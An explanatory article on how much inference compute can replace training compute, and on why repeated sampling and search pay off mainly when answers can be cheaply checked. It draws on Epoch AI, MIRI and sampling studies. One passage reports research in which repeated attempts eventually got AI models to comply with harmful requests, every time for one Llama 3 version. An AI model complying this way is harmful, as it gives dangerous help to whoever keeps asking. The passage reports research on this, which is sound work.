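# Why replacing training compute with inference compute depends on cheap checking of answers

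## What does it mean to replace training compute with inference compute?

Training compute is the computation used once to produce a model, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model on a new question. More of either can improve performance. A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model on more data, or keep a smaller model and use more computation on each question, for instance by generating a hundred answers and keeping the best one. Replacing training compute with inference compute means using the second method to reach a given level of performance.

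Researchers measure both kinds of compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and usually compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) with it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less.

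GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so a user could use a million times as much compute on a single question and still use only a thousandth of what the training took. For a popular service, the total is much larger. Villalobos and Atkinson suppose 300 million users who each send one 1,000-token query a day. Running the model for them for a year takes about ten times as much compute as training a model of GPT-3's size. Extra inference compute is therefore practical for a few hard questions but not for all of them. Better training improves every later answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that extra inference compute improves only the query at hand, but that a user can direct it to the queries that deserve it.

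Because inference compute can replace some training compute, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute could miss a smaller model that a firm runs with a lot of inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson also point out that AI companies might use models boosted by extra inference compute to speed up their own research.

### Curves of equal performance

A chart can show the tradeoff, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each point is one way of building and running a system, and each has some level of performance, such as the share of a set of problems that the system solves. A curve of equal performance connects all the points with the same performance. Over the useful part of the chart, the curve slopes downward, because a developer who uses less training compute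 has to use more inference compute to reach the same performance.

The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate, which is how many orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. At an exchange rate of 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to perform equally well. At an exchange rate of 2, it needs a hundred times as much.

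Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works through a case with an exchange rate of 1. A developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for running the model for all its users. By using ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, it reduces the total from 101 to 20 while giving users answers of the same quality. In general, total compute for a given answer quality is lowest when training compute equals inference compute multiplied by the exchange rate. With an exchange rate of 2 and a total of 300 zettaFLOP, the developer should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer that trains a huge model to answer very few questions can reduce its total by using less compute for training and more for inference.

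Inference compute can replace training compute only within a limited range. A developer cannot draw fewer than one sample, and past some point further samples stop helping, so more inference compute saves no more training compute. The range between those limits is the span of the trade-off. In practice researchers have to choose a cut-off, and Villalobos and Atkinson end the span where the marginal exchange rate becomes worse than 6 to 1. They estimated a span of one or two orders of magnitude for most techniques. Based on limited data, they expected a much longer span only for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

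### Ways to spend inference compute

A sample is one complete attempt by a model at a task. Language models pick each token with some randomness, so two samples for the same question can differ, and most of the methods below depend on that variation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between using extra compute to improve the attempts and using it to improve the choice among them.

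Longer reasoning uses extra compute within a single attempt, as the model writes out more intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes the early form, in which a user shows the model a few worked examples or tells it to think step by step. Many models now have a setting for this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, lists the same model at several reasoning levels, and the gains typically flatten out as reasoning gets longer. The setting is only a rough guide to the compute used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on the organisation's standard software setup, yet the low-effort run cost about $38,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000. Longer reasoning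 ends in one answer, so nobody has to choose among attempts, but the model does have to notice when a line of thought has gone wrong. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* describes this as a search against a check that exists only implicitly inside the model.

Best-of-n means drawing n samples and keeping the one that passes a check or gets the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used it on school arithmetic problems. They drew 100 solutions to each problem, had a second model estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the solution with the highest estimate. The gain was about as large as that from using a model 30 times the size. Best-of-n needs samples that differ and a way to tell better ones from worse ones. The one explicit assumption in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model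 Scale* (2026) is that the samples vary. The paper finds that this assumption fails on open-ended text, where choosing among samples did no better than taking a single one.

Majority voting picks an answer without a scorer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason through each question 40 times and returned the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to lead to different ones. The method needs final answers that a program can compare and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Voting on essays would first require a way to decide when two essays agree, since no two are identical.

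Search checks partial answers as the model works. The clearest example in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers with ordinary arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model then labels that position as sure, maybe or impossible, the program keeps the five most promising positions, and the process repeats until one number is left. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way and 4% with step-by-step reasoning alone. Unlike best-of-n, search needs a way to judge partial answers. The judgment can be rough, as long as it avoids enough dead ends to justify the compute it uses. For a writing task, where the researchers thought partial work was hard to score, they had the model compare several plans and vote for one.

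These methods also differ in how long users wait. Samples for best-of-n or voting can run in parallel on many machines. Longer reasoning has to run in sequence, and search mixes the two, as *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes.

### What people mean by verification

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the right one still has to be found. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, how often one can pick out the correct samples. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from using "verification" for three different ways of picking them out.

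One kind of checking is accepting or rejecting a single answer. A verifier is anything that does this, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a person with the answer key. Because a verifier checks each answer separately, the developer can keep drawing samples until one passes, and will know if none does. A verifier is reliable if it never accepts a wrong answer.

Ranking answers is weaker than checking them, because some answer always comes top, even when all of them are wrong. A reward model, which is trained to give an answer a score that predicts its quality, can rank a hundred answers. So can an AI judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare them. Cobbe and colleagues call their scoring model a verifier, and Kim finds that the word usually refers to a neural network used in place of the true test. Such a network functions as a reward model, and its scores can be wrong.

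Agreement among samples is different again because it compares the answers only with each other. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes how voting and scoring fail in different ways. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, even if a correct answer appears among the rarer ones. A good scorer can pick out a rare correct answer, but a larger set of samples also contains more confidently wrong answers, and the scorer will mistake some of them for correct ones.

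It also matters when the check is available. In Kim's example of competition mathematics, grading is trivial with the official answers, but checking a bare final answer without them is almost as hard as solving the problem. Researchers grading a benchmark may therefore think the task is checkable, while a user with a new problem of the same type has no such check.

### Four properties of a check

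Checks differ in cost, speed, error rate, and whether people agree on what counts as right. Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. That piece is about which tasks developers can easily train models to do, but most of the list also applies to choosing among samples.

The compute needed to check an answer matters relative to the compute needed to produce it. If producing a sample takes s units of compute and checking it takes c, then producing and checking n samples takes n × (s + c). When a check takes a hundred times as much compute as a sample, checking uses nearly the whole budget. In Wei's examples, checking a finished sudoku takes a fraction of the time needed to solve it, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

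A check can use little computation and still take years. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, but establishing that it benefits the general population would take years. A slow check can still help if it can run on many answers at once, but it rules out search, which needs a result after every step.

A verifier's error rate includes both rejecting right answers, which wastes samples, and accepting wrong ones (false positives), which ends the process with a bad result. Software test suites run quickly and take little compute, but they still produce false positives because a program can pass every test and fail on an untested input.

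People also have to agree on what a right answer is, or an error rate has no clear meaning. For example, it is easy to score an essay cheaply, quickly and consistently, but competent readers may disagree about whether the score measures its quality.

### A theorem and a funding decision

The first example is proving a stated theorem. A mathematician writes a conjecture in the language of Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, and asks a model to prove or disprove it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 such conjectures from the problems Paul Erdős left behind, all of them open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, counted 17 solved by 29 October 2026, with or without the help of AI. These proofs are hard to find, but Lean checks them quickly and at little cost.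 For practical purposes it does not accept a false proof, and mathematicians agree that a proof that passes settles the conjecture as written.

Suppose a foundation has money for one of two research projects and asks a model which to fund. The model can read both proposals and write a careful memo recommending one. The only direct check is to fund a project and wait, perhaps for years, and even then the foundation never learns what the other would have done. Funding both would be a better test, but it would spend the money that the choice was meant to save. The trustees may also disagree about what counts as success, since one may care about a discovery and another about the people whom the project trained.

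The funding decision has only two possible answers, so a handful of samples will very likely include the right one. The whole difficulty is telling which answer is right. For the theorem, the difficulty is finding a correct proof, which may take ten thousand attempts or never happen. If one turns up, Lean can verify it.

Suppose the mathematician and the foundation each get a thousand times more inference compute. The mathematician can draw a thousand times as many proofs and needs only one to pass. The foundation can collect a thousand memos and find, say, that 620 favour the first project. That is a good estimate of how often the model favours that project. Ten thousand more memos would improve the estimate, but they wouldn't show whether that project is the better choice. Longer reasoning may still help the foundation by catching a mistake in a budget or a flaw in a proposed experiment,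 but the extra compute helps much more with the theorem.

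## How much training compute can inference replace, with and without a cheap check?

Most estimates of how much training compute inference can replace trace back to a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson. They tested game-playing programs themselves, but for everything else they fitted curves to other groups' published results, so those estimates depend on what the other groups measured.

### The spans that Villalobos and Atkinson found

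The table gives the longest span found for each technique, in orders of magnitude. Step-by-step reasoning was also studied, but no span could be estimated for it because users at the time either asked for it or did not, and fitting a curve requires settings in between.

| Technique | Where they measured it | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining (training a small model on more data than its size would normally call for) | Language | 1.2 | 0.7 |
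| Pruning (deleting a model's least important weights and retraining it) | Images | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search (exploring possible moves before playing one) | The board game Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, limited checks | Computer programs | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, unlimited checks | Computer programs | 3 | 6 |

Overtraining and pruning do the reverse of the other techniques, using more training compute so that each answer takes less inference compute.

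Even in Hex, a simple, well-measured case, the amount of inference compute needed to replace training compute depended on how strong the program was. For weak players, a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. For strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced 1.6 of training compute. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other, because a program needed both a large network and a deep search to reach that level.

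### Limited and unlimited checks

Results on repeated sampling usually use one of two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is right, which suits someone who can check every sample, like the mathematician with Lean. N@k is the probability that at least one right answer remains after a system draws k samples and filters them down to n, which suits someone who can make only a few checks. With 10@1,000, for example, a system writes 1,000 programs and submits the ten it picks. Drawing more samples can never lower pass@k, but n@k levels off if the filter sometimes discards right answers.

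Villalobos and Atkinson fitted both measures to results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. With ten submissions allowed, about 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute (a factor of 28) replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. The span seemed the same for small and large models, but the data covered too few orders of magnitude for them to be confident of this.

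AlphaCode had a cheap but incomplete check on every sample and a full check on the ten programs it submitted. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes how it chose those ten. It first discarded programs that failed the example tests printed with the problem. It then ran the rest on tests written by a model, grouped the programs that behaved alike, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups.

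With unlimited checks, inference could replace much more training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's summary table gives 3 orders of magnitude of training compute for 6 of inference compute, while their main findings give 3 to 4 for 5 to 6. Their fitted curves gave up to 2 for about 3 or 4 with small models, and 4 for 6 close to perfect accuracy. Most of these figures imply 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of training compute, which is no better than the 1.45 they found with limited checks. The main benefit of unlimited checking is that the trade works over a much wider range, because one rare correct answer is enough when a check can recognise it.

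They had serious doubts about the long span because they got it by extending the curve over twice the range of the data behind it. Part of the difference between the two spans also comes from the assumed shapes of the curves. For pass@k, they assumed that accuracy climbs to 100% with enough samples, whereas for n@k they assumed that it levels off below 100%, at a height that depends on training compute.

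Results from Minerva, Google's 2022 model for mathematics, cast doubt on the estimate for unlimited checks. Minerva's pass@k levelled off at some number of samples, much as its n@k did. Villalobos and Atkinson thought AlphaCode's pass@k might do the same with enough samples. If so, their curve for unlimited checks would be wrong and the one for limited checks would apply. They had low confidence that unlimited checking would be as useful as they estimated.

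They also expected few economically important tasks to qualify, because they thought only tasks with a concrete goal in a formal system have a cheap check. Video games fit that description but matter little to the economy. They considered hacking and chip design more relevant. Their main example, though, is writing programs that pass automatic tests. How many important tasks qualify therefore depends largely on how much commercial software has tests good enough to show whether it does what the customer wants.

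For other tasks, they expected inference to replace less training compute. They estimated that in most language tasks, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about 1 order of magnitude of training compute, except where the task needs specific facts or skills that the smaller model lacks. For problems that need several steps of reasoning, or that break into easier parts, they estimated that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude could replace about 2. Later writers sometimes simplify this. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes their model to mean that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged, an exchange rate of exactly 1. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the rate was usually somewhat worse than that over the full range of the tradeoff, and that the range was limited.

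### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques as different as web browsing, prompting and repeated sampling, which researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They converted each improvement into the amount of extra training compute that would have produced it, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
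2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 10 means that the technique improves performance on that benchmark as much as 10 times the training compute would. The gain excludes inference compute, which Davidson and colleagues list separately. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and used about 10 times the inference compute. Cobbe and colleagues' trained scorer had a gain of more than 26 and used about 200 times the inference compute.

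Those multiples compare a model with itself. To get an exchange rate, one has to compare the small model's inference compute with that of the larger model it replaces, and small models use less compute per sample. Davidson and colleagues found that a 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode drawing a million samples beat a 9-billion-parameter version drawing a thousand, although the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The small model drew a thousand times as many samples but has about a thirtieth of the parameters, so if samples are equally long, it needed only about 33 times the inference compute. About 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute therefore replaced 2 of training compute, an exchange rate of about 0.75.

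Villalobos and Atkinson got 1.45 from the same system. One calculation compares two models, and the other uses the rate from a fitted curve. With so few models, the choice of method makes a large difference.

Davidson and colleagues discuss other weaknesses of compute-equivalent gain. A very high gain may only mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. They estimated that Minerva's special training data combined with majority voting had a gain of 6 on school arithmetic and 1.2 million on competition mathematics. They considered some of their estimates implausibly high, and suspected this was because they assumed that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Researchers also tend to publish benchmarks on which their technique does well. Extra training usually improves performance on many tasks at once, while a technique with the same measured gain may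 help on only one.

### The exchange without a verifier

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives more recent figures. It was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Ruiloba Portilla examined whether developers could get around such a limit by using more inference compute.

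Ruiloba Portilla collected public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Doing this separately for each group of models with similar training compute gave a set of curves of score against tokens.

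The curves levelled off on every benchmark and for models from every half-year period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores usually kept rising to a higher token count. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

The headline estimate, which comes from the science questions, is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. A figure of 1.4 would require about 2.8 million tokens, so rounding cannot explain the gap. The error has little effect on the main comparison, since 1.2 and 1.4 both fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2.

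Two problems with the data matter more. One is that the analysis counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, the compute needed to run a model once grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third of the compute per token. The 14.4-fold increase in tokens would then be only about a 4.5-fold increase in compute, and the exchange rate would be near 0.7. The rule is rough and individual models vary a lot, so this is more a guess about the direction of the error than a corrected estimate.

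The other problem is that each group mixes older and newer models. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. That ninefold drop is not much smaller than the 14-fold difference Ruiloba Portilla attributes to training compute. If one group has newer models than the other, the estimate could be too high or too low.

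OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so differences in release date don't affect a comparison between them. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every number of tokens, but which model gained more from further reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. These estimates use only two reasoning settings per model, so the exact ratios mean little.

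Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model may have done better on tau2-bench because the tasks were within its reach, and notes that the larger model's advantage tended to appear on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla also concludes that inference compute replaces training compute most effectively on hard tasks. That doesn't follow, because if a large model gains more from each extra token, giving both models more tokens leaves the small one further behind. On this evidence, inference compute replaces training compute better on easier tasks.

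Each model reasoned at some length and answered without a verifier, and the testers graded the answer afterwards. Ruiloba Portilla says the analysis does not capture repeated sampling and filtering. The estimate of 1.2 therefore applies to longer reasoning without a check, even though the questions have checkable answers. Nearly all the public data come from such questions, mostly in science and mathematics, so we can infer little from them about the exchange rate for an essay or a funding decision.

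This limits what the results can show about MIRI's proposed ban. The philosopher Toby Ord had worried that inference compute could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷, three orders of magnitude more. Ruiloba Portilla's levelling curves are evidence against so large a gain from a single attempt. But Villalobos and Atkinson estimated a gain of three orders of magnitude for tasks with unlimited checks, and the new data don't bear on that estimate.

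Ord has also estimated the exchange rate for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Using OpenAI's published charts for o1, he calculated that 100 times as much inference compute gives the same improvement as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, an exchange rate of 0.5. Epoch AI agrees that using more inference compute often seems more efficient when a model can solve the task at all, but it puts little weight on the 10,000 figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training method could change the slope a great deal. In one comparison of methods, the better one gained more than twice as much from the same increase in training.

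### How the exchange rate changes along the way

Since 2025, several groups have fitted formulas that include both training compute and the number of samples. They all use pass@k, so they assume that something recognises a correct answer whenever one appears.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on programming problems. Writing Q for pass@k and C for training compute, they found that this formula fitted well:

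log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The constants A, α, β and δ were estimated from data on smaller models with at most 32 samples. Lower values of the left-hand side mean better performance. The equation's predictions for larger models and more samples were off by about 8% on average.

The formula also gives an exchange rate. If performance stays the same, the number of orders of magnitude of extra samples needed to replace one order of training compute is

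(α + δ log k) / (β + δ log C)

Without the last term in the original formula, this rate would be the constant α/β. But Krajewski and colleagues found that extra samples help more when the model has had more training, which makes δ negative. As a developer replaces training compute with samples, C falls and k rises, and both worsen the rate. Each order of magnitude of training compute therefore takes more samples to replace than the last. Samples from smaller models take less compute, which offsets some of this increase.

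The pattern holds for mathematics too. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) covers models spanning about five orders of magnitude of training compute. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve for school arithmetic levelled off as training compute grew. With about 100 attempts it no longer levelled off, and with 10,000 the benefit of extra training was about three times as steep as with one, as measured by the exponent in the fitted formula. So a developer who plans to draw many samples and check them has more reason to train a better model, even though samples can replace some of the training.

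*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of choosing among samples with a scorer. In this model, extra samples help more than extra training data when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

All these estimates assume existing kinds of model, but a developer who expects to draw many samples could train a different one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on unusually large amounts of data with larger models trained with the standard ratio of data to model size. Both kinds had the same training compute and the same inference compute per answer, so the small models could draw more samples. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for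 one with 455 million. The small models did better on all eight tasks tested.

This suggests that earlier measurements may understate how much training compute sampling can replace, since they used models not designed for sampling. However, every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The result also depends heavily on the check, because with that inference budget the 37-million-parameter model draws about 27 samples per question and gets credit if any one of them is right.

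## Why do repeated attempts and search pay when answers can be checked?

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and a reliable verifier checks every sample. The developer fails only if all n samples fail. Samples from the same model and prompt are independent, so this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model is right 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one right answer, 300 have a 95% chance and 460 have a 99% chance. The 460 samples would contain four or five right answers on average, but without a verifier the developer would have to find them among more than 450 wrong ones.

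### What a success costs

A developer who stops at the first sample that passes needs 1/p samples on average. To see why, call the average E. The developer always draws one sample, and with probability 1 − p has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each sample costs g to generate and v to check, the expected cost of a success is

(g + v) / p

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01) needs an average of 100 attempts per success. If each attempt costs $1 to generate (g = $1) and one cent to check, a success costs about $101. If each check costs $100 because an expert has to read the answer, a success costs about $10,100, and free generation would lower that by only $100.

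The cost of checking an answer also affects whether a larger model is worth training. Suppose a larger model costs $20 per sample and is right 10% of the time.

| Expected cost of a success | Check costs one cent | Check costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model ($1 per sample, right 1% of the time) | $101 | $10,100 |
| Larger model ($20 per sample, right 10% of the time) | $200 | $1,200 |

With the cheap check, the smaller model costs half as much as the larger model. With the expensive check, it costs more than eight times as much, because the developer pays for ten times as many checks. When checks cost almost nothing, the smaller model is the better choice as long as its cost per sample is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. When checks make up most of the cost, the choice depends almost entirely on the success rate.

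Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that come with automatic tests. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These prices leave out the small cost of running the tests. The price of the five-attempt approach would be much higher if a programmer had to review every attempt.

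Smaller models don't always do better, even when checking answers takes little compute. Brown and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, at equal inference compute. The smaller one solved more problems in formal proof and in school and competition mathematics. The larger one was almost always better on programming contests, where its higher success rate more than made up for the extra compute per sample.

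### Why progress across many problems is slower

On any one problem, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially as the developer draws more. Average results over a set of problems improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that they often follow a power law. If c is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples, then

−log c ≈ a k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once c is near 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. With b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples.

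Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed results on 128 competition mathematics problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts. The average failure rate across problems follows a power law instead because some problems are far harder for the model than others.

Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's problems have a success rate of 10% per sample, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. Ten samples per problem would solve 19% of the benchmark, 100 would solve 43%, 1,000 would solve 68% and 10,000 would solve 91%. The score rises by about 25 points with each tenfold increase because the extra samples solve nearly all the problems left in one group and many in the next. Brown and colleagues saw nearly this pattern with Llama 3 and Google's Gemma models over several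 orders of magnitude in the number of samples.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent b depends on how many problems have a success rate p close to zero. The average share of problems left unsolved after k samples follows a power law with exponent b when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). If more of the problems have success rates near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly.

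One exception supports this explanation. When researchers repeatedly tried to get AI models to comply with harmful requests, success followed a power law for most models but rose faster for one version of Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had worked on that model within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average.

Developers can use this to forecast what more sampling will achieve, by running a modest trial, estimating how success rates are spread across problems, and calculating the curve from that spread. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent this way with about a tenth of the error they got by fitting the curve directly.

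### When p is effectively zero

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per programming problem from each of the Pythia models, a family of small research models, and none of the models solved any of the problems. They suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. After 10,000 failures on a problem, we can be 95% confident that p, the chance that a sample is correct, is below about 0.03%, but we can't tell whether it is one in 50,000 or one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, each success would cost an average of $10 billion if samples cost a cent each to generate and check. The developer would then have to raise p with more training, a better prompt or a different method.

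Some results make weak models look more capable than they are. On competition mathematics, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Those problems have short final answers, so a model that guesses correctly once in a thousand tries will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the correct solutions from the smaller Llama model and found sound reasoning in over 90%, but that model was much stronger and the problems were easier. Guessing is much less of a concern with formal proofs, because the whole argument has to pass the check.

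Drawing more samples also helps little when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because p is then close to 0 or 1 on each problem. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning, more samples and repeated revision on olympiad mathematics. Each helped up to a limit, and combining them helped more. But they had set the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give highly consistent answers so that others could reproduce the results. This setting probably lowered the limit for extra samples.

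### Checking each step

Search can solve problems that would take too many complete attempts. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so a developer who can check only finished solutions needs about a million attempts on average, or 21 million steps. If the developer can check every step, each takes two tries on average, and the whole solution takes about 40 tries.

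In general, if a solution has m steps and the chance of getting each one right is q, finding it takes on average 1/q^m complete attempts, but only m/q attempts at single steps if every step can be checked. Checking each step therefore makes the compute needed grow in proportion to the solution's length instead of exponentially.

Less frequent checks still give most of the benefit. With a check after every five steps, the model has to get four blocks right, and each takes 32 tries on average, for a total of 640 steps. With a check only at the halfway point and the end, it takes about 20,000 steps, which is a thousand times fewer than with a single check at the end.

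The step checks don't have to be reliable either, provided that the final one is. Suppose each step check accepts every right step but also one wrong step in ten. About 15% of the solutions are then right in every step, so the developer has to build about seven on average and run the final check on each. This takes about 245 steps in total, six times as many as with perfect step checks but far fewer than the 21 million needed without step checks.

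The hard part is checking whether a step leads towards a solution. Lean, the proof assistant, can immediately reject a step that breaks the rules of logic. But a legal step can still be bad, for instance if it replaces the goal with a stronger claim that is false. A proof-search program therefore combines Lean's exact check of legality with the model's rough guess about which positions look promising. A wrong guess can waste compute, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

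### An olympiad with a limited number of checks

In programming contests, checks are accurate but limited. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants get six problems, each divided into subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem for official scoring. A model can write far more programs than that, so it has to choose which to submit.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 contest. For each subtask, the model wrote 5,000 programs. The researchers ran these programs on 100 test inputs, generated by other programs the model had written, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. The model then compared pairs of programs from different groups, with each group in about ten comparisons, and the system submitted programs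 from the groups that won most often.

With 5,000 programs per subtask, the method scored 446.75 out of 600, which would have placed 26th and earned a gold medal. With 50 programs per subtask, it scored 332.27. The margin for gold was narrow, since the best silver medallist scored 436.72, and the 5,000-program score comes from a single run. An OpenAI system scored 533.29 on the same contest, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used.

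Generating the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens, and comparing them to choose which to submit used another 7.3 billion. Even so, the system scored lower than it would have with unlimited submissions, and the gap widened as the number of programs grew. In 4 of the 39 subtasks, the best program wasn't in any of the 50 top-ranked groups.

Selection methods that used less compute did much worse. Submitting from the largest groups, as AlphaCode did, scored 299.87, and picking programs at random scored 300.10. On problems this hard, most programs are wrong, so a group's size is a poor guide to whether its programs are right.

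### Formal proofs

A proof assistant makes it easy to check answers that are proofs. Earlier benchmarks of unsolved problems mostly required a concrete object that a program could test, such as a particular graph. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and that the testing programs can be unreliable. In July 2026, the organisers of one such benchmark removed two problems because the programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

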